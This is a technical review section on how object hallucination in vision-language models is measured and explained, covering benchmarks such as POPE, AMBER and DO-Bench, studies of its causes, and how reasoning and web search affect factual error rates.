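GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, mentioned 67 per cent of the objects, compared with 49 per cent for the open model Qwen-VL. In GPT-4V's captions, 4.6 per cent of the objects mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 5.5 per cent in Qwen-VL's. However, 31 per cent of GPT-4V's captions mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 24 per cent of Qwen-VL's, probably because GPT-4V mentioned more objects. Which model is better depends on whether the reader needs a complete description or one that avoids mentioning absent objects. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which people with impaired vision disagreed about which matters more.

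### Gaps in the labels

CHAIR also needs a fixed list of objects, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out. An invented candle doesn't count as an error, because "candle" is not one of the 80 MSCOCO categories. AMBER lists 337 objects, but matching words to a list still causes mistakes. The program may count the colour orange as a fruit, or find "water" in "water bottle" and flag water as absent from the image.

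Missing labels cause the opposite problem, because a caption that correctly mentions an unlabelled object appears to contain a hallucination. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examined Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, and found that most of the label errors were objects nobody had marked, especially small ones.

Unlabelled objects distort the score more as models improve. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects, of which 3 are absent and 2 are present but unlabelled. CHAIRᵢ counts all 5 as errors and gives a score of 5 per cent, although 2 of the 5 are correct. A model that detected fewer small objects could get a better score.

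### Asking yes or no

To avoid the difficulties of reading captions, Li and colleagues asked models direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each. Three questions are about objects in the picture and three are about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which give three versions of the test:

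- Random: any category that is not in the picture.
- Popular: the categories that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this picture.
- Adversarial: absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in this picture.

For a photograph of a laptop on a desk, the absent object in a question might be a zebra in the random version, a person in the popular version and a keyboard in the adversarial version. InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for about 16 per cent of the absent objects in the random version and 45 per cent in the adversarial one, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

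POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes". The table shows what a model would score with each of three strategies that don't use the pictures.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 100% | 67% |
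| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A model that always answers "no" never claims that an absent object is present, yet it gets a lower F1 than a model that always answers "yes". Among early models, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to practically every question and had an F1 of 67 per cent, while LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95 per cent of the time and scored only slightly higher. An F1 of about 67 per cent may therefore show no ability to recognise objects.

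Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they reworded the prompts for LLaVA, its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent, while its F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 per cent. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so rewording the question could hardly have changed its F1. The result would be more convincing if it came from a model that also answered "no" regularly.

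They also checked whether the answers matched the models' captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned only five of them. This is some evidence of consistency, though most of those objects were probably absent and unlikely to appear in a caption anyway. MiniGPT-4 also answered "yes" for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned, so it did not confirm about 7 per cent of them.

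### Correcting the answers

POPE relies on the MSCOCO labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck these labels for all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3 per cent had the wrong answer and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for instance, and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" questions, 1.7 per cent had the wrong answer, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background, and 4.3 per cent were ambiguous. For example, whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" depends on the definition.

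Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and ranked 17 open models again. InternVL2.5 with 26 billion parameters fell from first to tenth, while the version with 78 billion rose from twelfth to second. The larger version answered "yes" less often and had lost points under the old labels for correctly saying that objects were absent. In the random version of the test, the number of false "yes" answers roughly doubled for most models, because many of these answers had matched the old labels.

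Better labels don't make the test much harder. Many of the models answered more than 90 per cent of both kinds of question correctly, so POPE can no longer clearly distinguish between good models.

### Colours, positions and edited pictures

A caption can mention only objects that are present and still misdescribe them. AMBER therefore also includes questions about attributes (an object's state, number or action) and about relations between objects. GPT-4V rejected 90 per cent of the absent objects it was asked about, but was right on only 80 per cent of the attribute questions and 84 per cent of the relation questions. The relation questions cover only whether two objects touch, and AMBER doesn't check attributes or relations in a model's open-ended descriptions.

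AMBER calculates precision and recall for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of zero. But the right answer to every question in AMBER about an object's existence is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on that part. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), but the original results cover only models from 2023.

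*HallusionBench* (2023) is designed to distinguish misreading a picture from ignoring it. It has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps, posters and optical illusions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that some questions depend on the picture, while others use it to supplement general knowledge. Many figures come in pairs, an original and a version edited so that the right answer changes.

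Suppose a chart shows Russia as the largest country by area, and an edited copy swaps its bar with Canada's. A model that answers "Russia" both times is probably relying on what it learned from text. If it also misreads a chart of invented data, which it couldn't have learned beforehand, the more likely cause is that it reads pictures poorly. One wrong answer isn't enough to identify the cause, because a model may miss a small edit and then rely on general knowledge. The pairs also reveal a bias towards "yes". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that two early open models, LLaVA 1.5 and MiniGPT4-v2, did well on the test's positive questions but worse on its negative ones.

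### Scores for newer commercial models

Most published scores on CHAIR and POPE come from open models, many of them small. Researchers can run these models cheaply, inspect them and modify them. The scores are weak evidence of how often the leading commercial chatbots describe objects that are not there.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tested three commercial models alongside open ones. (They are a different group from the one behind AMBER.) They used an image generator to create 124 scenes. Each contains one unexpected object and lacks one that would normally be there, which they removed by editing. They then asked ten yes-or-no questions per scene:

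- Four ask about the unexpected object in the full picture. The first is neutral, and the others begin with a false claim that the object is absent, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain".
- Four ask about the missing object in the same way, with false claims that it is present.
- Two repeat the neutral question about the unexpected object with closer views, one showing it with its surroundings and one showing it almost alone.

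If a model answers that an object is absent from the full picture but recognises it in a close-up, it probably has trouble finding the object in a cluttered scene. If it changes its answer only after a false claim, the claim caused the change, because the picture is the same.

The researchers summarise the close-up questions as

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of denials in the two closer views

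For the false claims, let e₀ to e₃ be the error percentages at the four levels. The average error along the curve is

E = (½e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + ½e₃) / 3

and PriorRobust is 100 minus the average of E for the two objects. Suppose a model denies the present object 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time as the claims get stronger, so E is 25. If it accepts the missing object 0, 10, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, E is 10. PriorRobust is then 82.5.

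The table gives the results for six models. The two error columns are calculated from the published scores, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Claimed an absent object | Denied a present object | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 88.5% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 2.8% | 12.0% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
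| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8% | 1.7% | 25.5% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 1.1% | 26.6% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 37.7% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 67.9 | 21.8 |

Gemini was the most accurate, but it claimed that absent objects were present more than twice as often as Claude and almost five times as often as GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 made an error, it nearly always said that a present object was absent. Someone worried about object hallucination might therefore choose a model that ranks second in accuracy. Small differences in accuracy mean little because the published figures imply that "yes" was the right answer to about two thirds of the commercial models' questions, but only 60 per cent of LLaVA's.

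PerceptionAbility has the same weakness as POPE's F1. It counts only denials, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100. One version of InstructBLIP got only 29 per cent of all the questions right but scored 89.1, higher than GPT-5.2.

The name PriorRobust is also somewhat misleading, because the test measures whether a model resists a user's false claims, not whether it resists the language prior. That is closer to the problem of models giving way to objections. A model could resist every such claim and still add absent objects to its captions because of its language prior.

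The scenes are artificial, but Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 real photographs and reported the same general trends. All three commercial models are older than the leading models of autumn 2026. The test also uses only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show how often these models mention absent objects when they describe a picture freely.

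## Why do captions describe absent objects?

When a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the picture, the error may have one of three causes. The vision encoder may have represented the picture poorly, the language prior may have outweighed an accurate representation, or the model may have learned from its training captions to mention things that weren't visible in the images. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by testing the encoder alone, removing or editing the picture, and altering the numbers inside the model.

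### Details the encoder misses

Many open models use a vision encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. If two different pictures get almost the same numbers, the language part may be unable to tell them apart. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for such pairs. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 according to CLIP, but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained without text.

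According to *un²CLIP* (2025), the resulting benchmark has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visual detail, including colour, number, viewpoint, written text and the direction something faces. Only one of the nine, the presence of specific features, directly concerns whether something is there, so these blind spots explain a wrong colour or number more easily than an invented fork. The pairs also can't be used to estimate how often CLIP fails, because Tong and colleagues chose them because CLIP fails on them.

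CLIP compares a whole picture with a caption using a single similarity score. A language model usually receives separate numbers for each patch of the picture, which may preserve differences that the single score loses. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder* (2024) argues that text-generating models can extract more information from the same image encoder than CLIP does. A chatbot may therefore distinguish some pictures that CLIP confuses.

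Small objects are another weakness. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, made three pictures in which a car got smaller while a person stayed the same size. The model's score for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while its score for "person" hardly changed. Three pictures are too few to establish a rule. A weak signal could make a model overlook a distant car or mistake it for something else, but the car was present in all three pictures, so the result doesn't explain why a model would add a car to an empty road.

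Ma and colleagues then changed the opening words of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road,". The score for "car" rose sharply even when they replaced the photograph with a blank image, so the encoder can't have caused the rise.

### Testing the encoder alone

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the open model LLaVA-1.5 caused its errors. They took yes-or-no questions from POPE that the model had answered wrongly and tested its CLIP encoder alone on them, comparing each picture with the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The encoder was right 83 per cent of the time. They conclude that the encoder detects objects reliably and that the errors come mainly from the language part.

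Their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The table shows what their published accuracy, precision and recall imply about the two kinds of error.

| LLaVA's error | Share of the errors tested | Encoder right |
|---|---|---|
| Denied a present object | about 82% | 98% |
| Claimed an absent object | about 18% | about 15% |

A program that always answered "present" would have scored about 82 per cent, almost the same as the encoder. On the questions where LLaVA said an absent object was present, the encoder made the same mistake about 85 per cent of the time. This may partly reflect the chosen similarity threshold, since a low enough threshold makes an encoder accept nearly everything. The test is good evidence that LLaVA can lose information between the encoder and the answer, but little evidence that the encoder was right when LLaVA invented something.

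Ren and colleagues also measured how much the picture changed LLaVA's word probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture changed the prediction less when the model was wrong. In one example, a larger LLaVA model wrote "seven" when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, as it did without the picture.

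The language-prior explanation predicts a small difference, but a poor encoder could also produce one by supplying evidence too weak to have an effect. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues also define visual object hallucination as an answer that hardly depends on the picture, so their definition assumes much of what the experiment was meant to show.

### Dividing out the language prior

Comparing the two predictions also suggests a correction, which researchers call contrastive decoding. Suppose a model has written "On the table there is a" and gives these probabilities to the next word. (Other words share the rest.)

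| Next word | With the picture | Without the picture | First squared, divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| cloth | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.625 |

"Fork" wins at first, but "cloth" wins after the correction. If these were the only two candidates, rescaling would give "cloth" 78 per cent. The general rule is

corrected score = p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

and α = 1 gives the last column. The ratio in brackets measures what the picture did. It cut the probability of "fork" to 0.6 times its former value and multiplied that of "cloth" by 2.5. The picture counted against "fork", but the word had started so far ahead that it still won.

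If there is no fork in the picture, this is the error that a strong language prior would cause. But the same four numbers could come from a picture in which a napkin half hides a fork, and then the correction would remove a true statement.

The correction does improve scores. Ren and colleagues' refined version, which raises α when the two predictions are more alike, increased LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 79.0 to 83.8 per cent. (The refinement is modest. At the average differences they measured, α would be about 1.45 for right answers and 1.59 for wrong ones.)

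Part of the gain may come from squaring the probabilities, which makes the likelier answer even likelier, rather than from correcting for the language prior. If a model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 with the picture, and 0.5 each without it, the prior favours neither answer, but the correction still raises "yes" to 0.69. This could affect the comparison because the uncorrected model picked its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.

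Always taking the most likely answer is a simpler way to get this benefit. Ma and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 and scored 88.7 per cent on the random version of POPE, compared with 87.1 per cent for the refined correction. But the correction scored about 3 points higher on the popular and adversarial versions. Those versions ask about absent objects that a model is more likely to predict, so the correction's lead there is better evidence that the language prior contributes. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups may have used different settings.

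The correction has drawbacks. The model has to run twice for every token, once with the picture and once without. The correction can also make a model miss more of the objects that are present. With α = 1, the share of InstructBLIP's "yes" answers that were right rose from 82 to 97 per cent, but the share of present objects it recognised fell from 79 to 74 per cent. Dividing by a very small number can also give a high score to a word with little support. A word with a probability of 0.01 with the picture and 0.0001 without it would get a corrected score of 1, ahead of "cloth". Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this can occasionally happen.

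### Why errors come late in a caption

A longer caption gives the model more of its own text to continue. In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the picture affected each word LLaVA-1.5 wrote. The effect was strong for objects named early and dropped sharply after roughly the first fifth of the caption. In a sample of 100, the hallucination rate was about ten times higher after that point than before it. Two existing correction methods, one of them contrastive, kept the picture's influence somewhat higher but didn't reverse the decline.

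Models tend to name large, obvious objects early in a caption and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. When Chen and colleagues asked a LLaVA model to describe the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see things first, absent objects appeared much earlier in the captions. At least part of the usual tendency for absent objects to appear late therefore comes from the order in which models mention things, not from the length of the preceding text.

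Liu and colleagues have better evidence that the earlier text does some harm. They asked the model to describe any element of the picture in a single word or phrase, then looked up the probability it gave to each object from its caption. These probabilities separated real from absent objects with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for those from when the model wrote the caption. The picture, encoder and language part were the same both times, so the improvement must come from the different prompt and the absence of earlier text.

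When the check was used to choose among ten captions, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.4 to 7.3 per cent. But the check can also penalise small objects that are in the image, because asking for one word favours objects that stand out. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of captions to choose from, the share of objects in the image that the chosen caption mentioned fell from 77 to 70 per cent.

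### Familiar objects with a part removed

To test how expectations affect models' answers, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove an expected part from a familiar object, such as the engines from an aeroplane. They then asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. People checked all 118 edited images and discarded failed or unnatural edits.

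Ten commercial and open models correctly reported the part as visible 93 to 98 per cent of the time on the original photographs, but correctly reported it as not visible only 44 to 75 per cent of the time on the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst, though most of Claude's errors were hedged: it called the missing part "hard to see" in 40 per cent of cases and "clearly visible" in 16 per cent. Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" in 52 per cent.

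The high scores on the originals don't show that the models used the images, because a model that assumed every aeroplane has engines would also get them all right.

Guo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. Claude's accuracy rose from 44 to 58 per cent when it was told this before answering, and most of the other models also stayed well below 80 per cent. Letting three of the models crop and adjust the pictures helped little. One crop clearly showed an aeroplane without its horizontal stabiliser, but the model said the stabiliser had been "cropped out".

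These results show that expectations can override a picture, even in fairly recent commercial models. The expectations may not be in the language part, because an encoder trained on millions of pictures of aeroplanes with engines could also produce numbers that suggest engines.

The pictures were also hard for specialised object detectors. At its default setting, the detector OWLv2 correctly marked 84 per cent of the removed parts as absent but found only 47 per cent of the parts in the original photographs. At a more sensitive setting, it found 80 per cent of the parts in the originals but marked only 42 per cent of the removed ones as absent. Some parts were evidently difficult to see, which would give expectation more influence on the answers. The set is small, and Guo and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the problem exists, not as a ranking of models.

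### What training captions teach

Training captions are one source of a language prior. Even accurate captions can cause errors. Pictures of laptops often include a mouse, so a model learns to associate the two and can mention a mouse that isn't there. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model describing a picture of a taxi also mentioned a suitcase and a truck. The adversarial version of POPE asks about things that usually accompany the objects in the picture, and InstructBLIP accepted more absent objects as present in this version than in the random one.

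Those examples don't show where the model learned the association, since ordinary text also mentions laptops and mice together. In 2022 Ali Furkan Biten and colleagues tested the role of captions more directly by altering the sentences used to train captioning systems so that objects appeared together less predictably, without adding pictures. The systems then mentioned fewer absent objects, so the caption data was at least part of the cause in those older systems.

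Some training captions mention objects that aren't visible in the picture, which is a separate problem. Suppose that 30 per cent of the training captions for laptop pictures with no visible mouse mention one. The model then minimises its training penalty by giving "mouse" a 30 per cent probability for such pictures. A perfect encoder wouldn't prevent this, because the model would be correctly predicting what caption writers write.

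Training on machine-written captions makes a model more likely to describe absent objects. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA model partly on descriptions and conversations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had to produce fluent, detailed text from human-written captions and lists of object locations, without access to the pictures. Any detail it added was therefore a guess, however plausible.

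Very detailed training captions may also teach a model to keep writing after it has named everything it can recognise. Yue and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to stop sooner. In a comparison by Liu, Wen and colleagues, this method shortened LLaVA's captions from about 101 to 79 words or tokens and cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 50 to 39 per cent. Shorter captions nearly always score better on CHAIR, but the balance between naming present objects and avoiding absent ones also improved slightly, so much of the removed text was probably unsupported. This result doesn't separate the effect of detailed training captions from the effect of text earlier in the caption, because stopping sooner reduces both.

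### Planting an absent object

Instead of waiting for an error, researchers can try to cause one. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, added the idea of an object to the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. To get a direction for "dog", for example, they recorded the model's activations when it read "Tell me about dog" and subtracted the average for unrelated words. They added this direction while the model was writing its answer:

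new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (direction of length 1)

Here α is the strength of the injection, so at α = 0.2 the added part is a fifth as long as the original. In another experiment, the researchers took a direction from pictures of the object and added it only where the model processes the image.

The experiment used 108 photographs, each paired with an object that was absent according to the photograph's labels. The table shows how often a one-sentence caption mentioned that object.

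| Change to the model | Captions mentioning the absent object |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random direction, or a different object's direction | 0% |
| Object's direction while answering, strength 0.2 | 5% |
| Object's direction while answering, strength 0.4 | 42% |
| Object's visual direction in the image tokens, strength 0.2 | 87% |

The random directions rule out the possibility that just any disturbance would have made the model name these objects. The experiment shows that a false signal can produce an object hallucination whether it enters with the image or while the model is writing.

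The two injections used different directions, strengths and depths in the network, so the gap between 42 and 87 per cent doesn't mean that visual errors are about twice as common or as powerful. The visual injection worked only in the earlier layers, and text-derived directions had no such effect when added to the image tokens.

Answers to yes-or-no questions were much less sensitive to the injections. The model wrongly answered "yes" when asked about the absent object for 7 per cent of the photographs without an injection and 12 to 19 per cent with one. Injecting random directions or unrelated objects raised the rate by similar amounts. A model can therefore do well on a test like POPE and still describe an absent object in a caption. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way as the ones they induced.

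### Why attention is a poor guide

Another way to look for a cause is to measure attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token or part of the image contributes to the next step. If the language prior causes hallucinations, the model might place less attention on the image when it names an absent object than when it names a real one. Some earlier studies reported this pattern and used it to detect errors.

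*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found the same overall pattern in LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 pictures. But at the same position in a caption, the model usually gave the image at least as much attention when naming an absent object as when naming a real one. The invented figures below show how both can be true.

| | Real objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention early in the caption | 0.50 | 0.55 |
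| Image attention late in the caption | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Share of mentions that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average image attention | 0.44 | 0.31 |

In both halves of a caption, words for absent objects get more attention on the image than words for objects that are present. But most absent objects are mentioned late, when attention on the image is low for every word, so their average over the whole caption is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

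Repetition distorts the comparison too. A model usually attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, and captions repeat real objects more often than absent ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the difference between real and absent objects disappeared. High attention to the image also doesn't prove that a model used it well, because some parts of an image attract attention without providing useful information.

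Chen and colleagues found the same problem in finished detectors. When they replaced the picture with a blank grey one but kept the original caption, two attention-based detectors worked almost as well as before, because they relied mostly on where words came in the caption. In the small-objects-first test, where that clue fails, they did little better than chance.

HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built, handles the clues separately. One part estimates f, the probability that an object is real, from detailed attention patterns and the model's confidence. It trains on data in which position and repetition give nothing away. Another part estimates g, the same probability, from position and repetition alone. The combined estimate is

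probability that the object is real = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

If f is 0.6 but the word comes late and g is only 0.3, the result is 0.39. When GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe flagged, the share of LLaVA's captions with an absent object fell from 52 to 18 per cent. Without the detailed attention patterns, HaloProbe reduced the share to 20 per cent, and without position and repetition, only to 37 per cent. So a detector can help remove many errors while revealing little about what caused them. Zohrabi and colleagues prefer deleting words afterwards because they found that altering the model's internal signals can make captions repetitive or unnatural.

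### Which explanation fits which error?

To sort individual errors, Chen and colleagues gave the model its own caption with a grey image and checked whether it still predicted the absent object at the same point. If it did, they classed the error as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive. For language-based errors, detectors that read a model's internal signals did clearly better than those using only output probabilities, but not for image-sensitive ones, which suggests that the two groups differ.

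The method probably attributes too many errors to language. Given the words "a laptop on a desk with a", the model may predict "mouse" without the picture, even if it originally wrote "mouse" because it mistook a dark smudge for one.

An encoder that loses detail best explains wrong colours, numbers and directions, and objects that the model overlooks or confuses with something similar. It also explains some absent objects, especially when the model has misread something small. A strong language prior best explains an absent object that suits the scene, appears late in the caption and persists in the blank-picture test. Training captions that are accurate but lopsided help to create that prior. Training captions that mention things the picture doesn't show are the likelier cause when a model routinely adds the same sort of unsupported detail, such as a mood or an extra background object,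 though no experiment described here isolates their effect in a current commercial model. The missing engines are consistent with a learned expectation, which could be in the encoder, the language part or both.

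## How much do longer reasoning and web search help?

Reasoning and web search can both be used to test the proposed causes. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it replies, which gives it more computation but no new facts. A search tool supplies facts but doesn't make the model better at working things out. If a model gives a wrong birthday because it never learned the right one, search should correct the error but reasoning should not. Only reasoning should help if the model miscounts letters because it answers too quickly.

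The simplest cases fit this well. Reasoning models count letters far more reliably, as described earlier. SimpleQA's questions mostly need one obscure fact, and GPT-5 without search answered 49 per cent of them correctly in the test by Kalai and colleagues. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5-thinking with search, which is close to the maximum because about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. The two tests may have used different settings, but a gap of 46 points is hard to explain unless the model lacked or couldn't recall most of the facts it missed without search.

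An improvement after reasoning is harder to interpret than one after search. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps a model recall stored facts, so the improvement doesn't prove that the error was computational.

### Did reasoning make models less truthful?

In April 2025 OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. Many people took this as evidence that reasoning causes hallucinations.

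The comparison doesn't show that, because o1 is also a reasoning model, and OpenAI had earlier reported that it hallucinated less than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. The accuracy figures support this, with o3 right on 59 per cent of the questions and o1 on 47 per cent. If all these rates are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92 per cent of them and o1 63 per cent. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per hundred questions.

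OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, shows that the increase wasn't permanent. When models wrote biographies from the FActScore test without search, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 24.2 per cent for o3, 5.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 3.7 per cent for GPT-5-thinking. One reasoning model did much worse than GPT-4o and its successor did somewhat better, so differences in training probably matter more than whether a model reasons. With search, the rates fell to 5.7 per cent for o3 and 1.0 per cent for GPT-5-thinking. Search removed about three quarters of the errors in both models, which is what we would expect if most of the errors came from missing knowledge.

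o3 did well when it didn't need to know anything about real people. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial grid worlds whose true state the testers know. On the 12 settings that models found hardest, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17.8 per cent in what appears to be its thinking mode and 19.5 per cent without it, which is a small gain for a task of this kind. The benchmark's developers picked these settings because several models did badly on them, so reasoning may help more on easier ones.

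### More claims, more mistakes

A longer answer can contain more errors even if each claim in it is more reliable. Suppose a model makes 20 claims without reasoning, of which 10 per cent are false, and 40 claims with reasoning, of which 7 per cent are false. The number of false claims rises from 2 to 2.8 on average. Errors increase whenever the number of claims grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

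Fan and colleagues found something similar when they varied how much two models reasoned about legal questions. They checked at most five claims from each answer, so the claim counts in the table understate how much longer the answers became. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Wrong claims, share | Wrong claims, number |
|---|---|---|---|
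| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | about 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | about 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | about 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | about 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | about 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | about 651 |

GPT-5.2 did much better with reasoning than without it, but its results went up and down as the reasoning effort increased. At high effort, Opus cited 1,073 different sources instead of 734, but its error rate fell only slightly. Because it also made more claims, the sample contained about 100 more false ones.

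Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's average rate across all subjects in the test from 58.8 to 53.8 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, at 76.8 per cent compared with 75.8.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could work out or look up. For example, a problem may omit the length of a book and ask how many pages are left to read. The model should point out that the length is missing, but if it has learned to finish every calculation, it may assume a length and carry on.

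*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many were of this kind, and others had false premises or answers that nobody knows. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training concentrates on. Using a larger model made little difference.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often answer unsolvable problems anyway. If so, the kind of reward for abstaining described earlier would probably help more than longer reasoning.

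Reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention, though. In a separate experiment with short questions about obscure or invented things, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning switched on, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. These findings don't contradict the AbstentionBench results, since the models are newer and the questions differ from most of those in AbstentionBench, but they do show that reasoning doesn't always make models overconfident.

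### What search changes

With a search tool, the model writes a query and receives a list of links with short extracts. It may open some of the pages or search again. The software adds the retrieved text to the context, and the model uses it to write an answer, usually with citations. The facts it needs no longer have to be in its parameters, but it has to read its sources correctly, so factuality depends partly on faithfulness to those sources.

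Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores from a Google test called FACTS. On questions that models had to answer from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 per cent, GPT-5 55.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4. On the part that allowed search, they scored 73.2, 77.7 and 83.8 per cent. The gap between the best and worst of the three was 46 points without search and 11 with it, which suggests that how many facts a model has memorised matters less when it can look them up. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped.

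### HalluHard

Short questions with one indisputable answer are the easiest case for a search engine. HalluHard tests longer conversations about specialised subjects. Of its 950 starting questions, 250 each cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 cover programming. Each conversation has three turns, with another language model playing the user and asking the two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

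In the first three subjects, an automated judge splits the answers into claims and checks whether each claim's cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The judge can search several times and fetch full documents, including PDFs. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

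Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge marks each answer as a whole. An answer fails if it contains even one invented package, import or function, such as a "dataframe" imported from the Python library NumPy, which doesn't have one.

The table shows the hallucination rates without and with search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
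| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The average is slightly odd because it combines the share of wrong claims in three subjects with the share of faulty answers in the fourth. The rates without search are much higher than one would expect in ordinary conversation, because the test was harsh and required models to supply exact references from memory. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

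Search halved Opus's average error rate but made no clear difference in two of the eight comparisons. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases rose by 2 points, less than it changed between levels of reasoning effort. Opus's error rate on programming rose by 3 points, which could be chance with 600 answers in each condition. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the error on research and medical questions, but less of it elsewhere.

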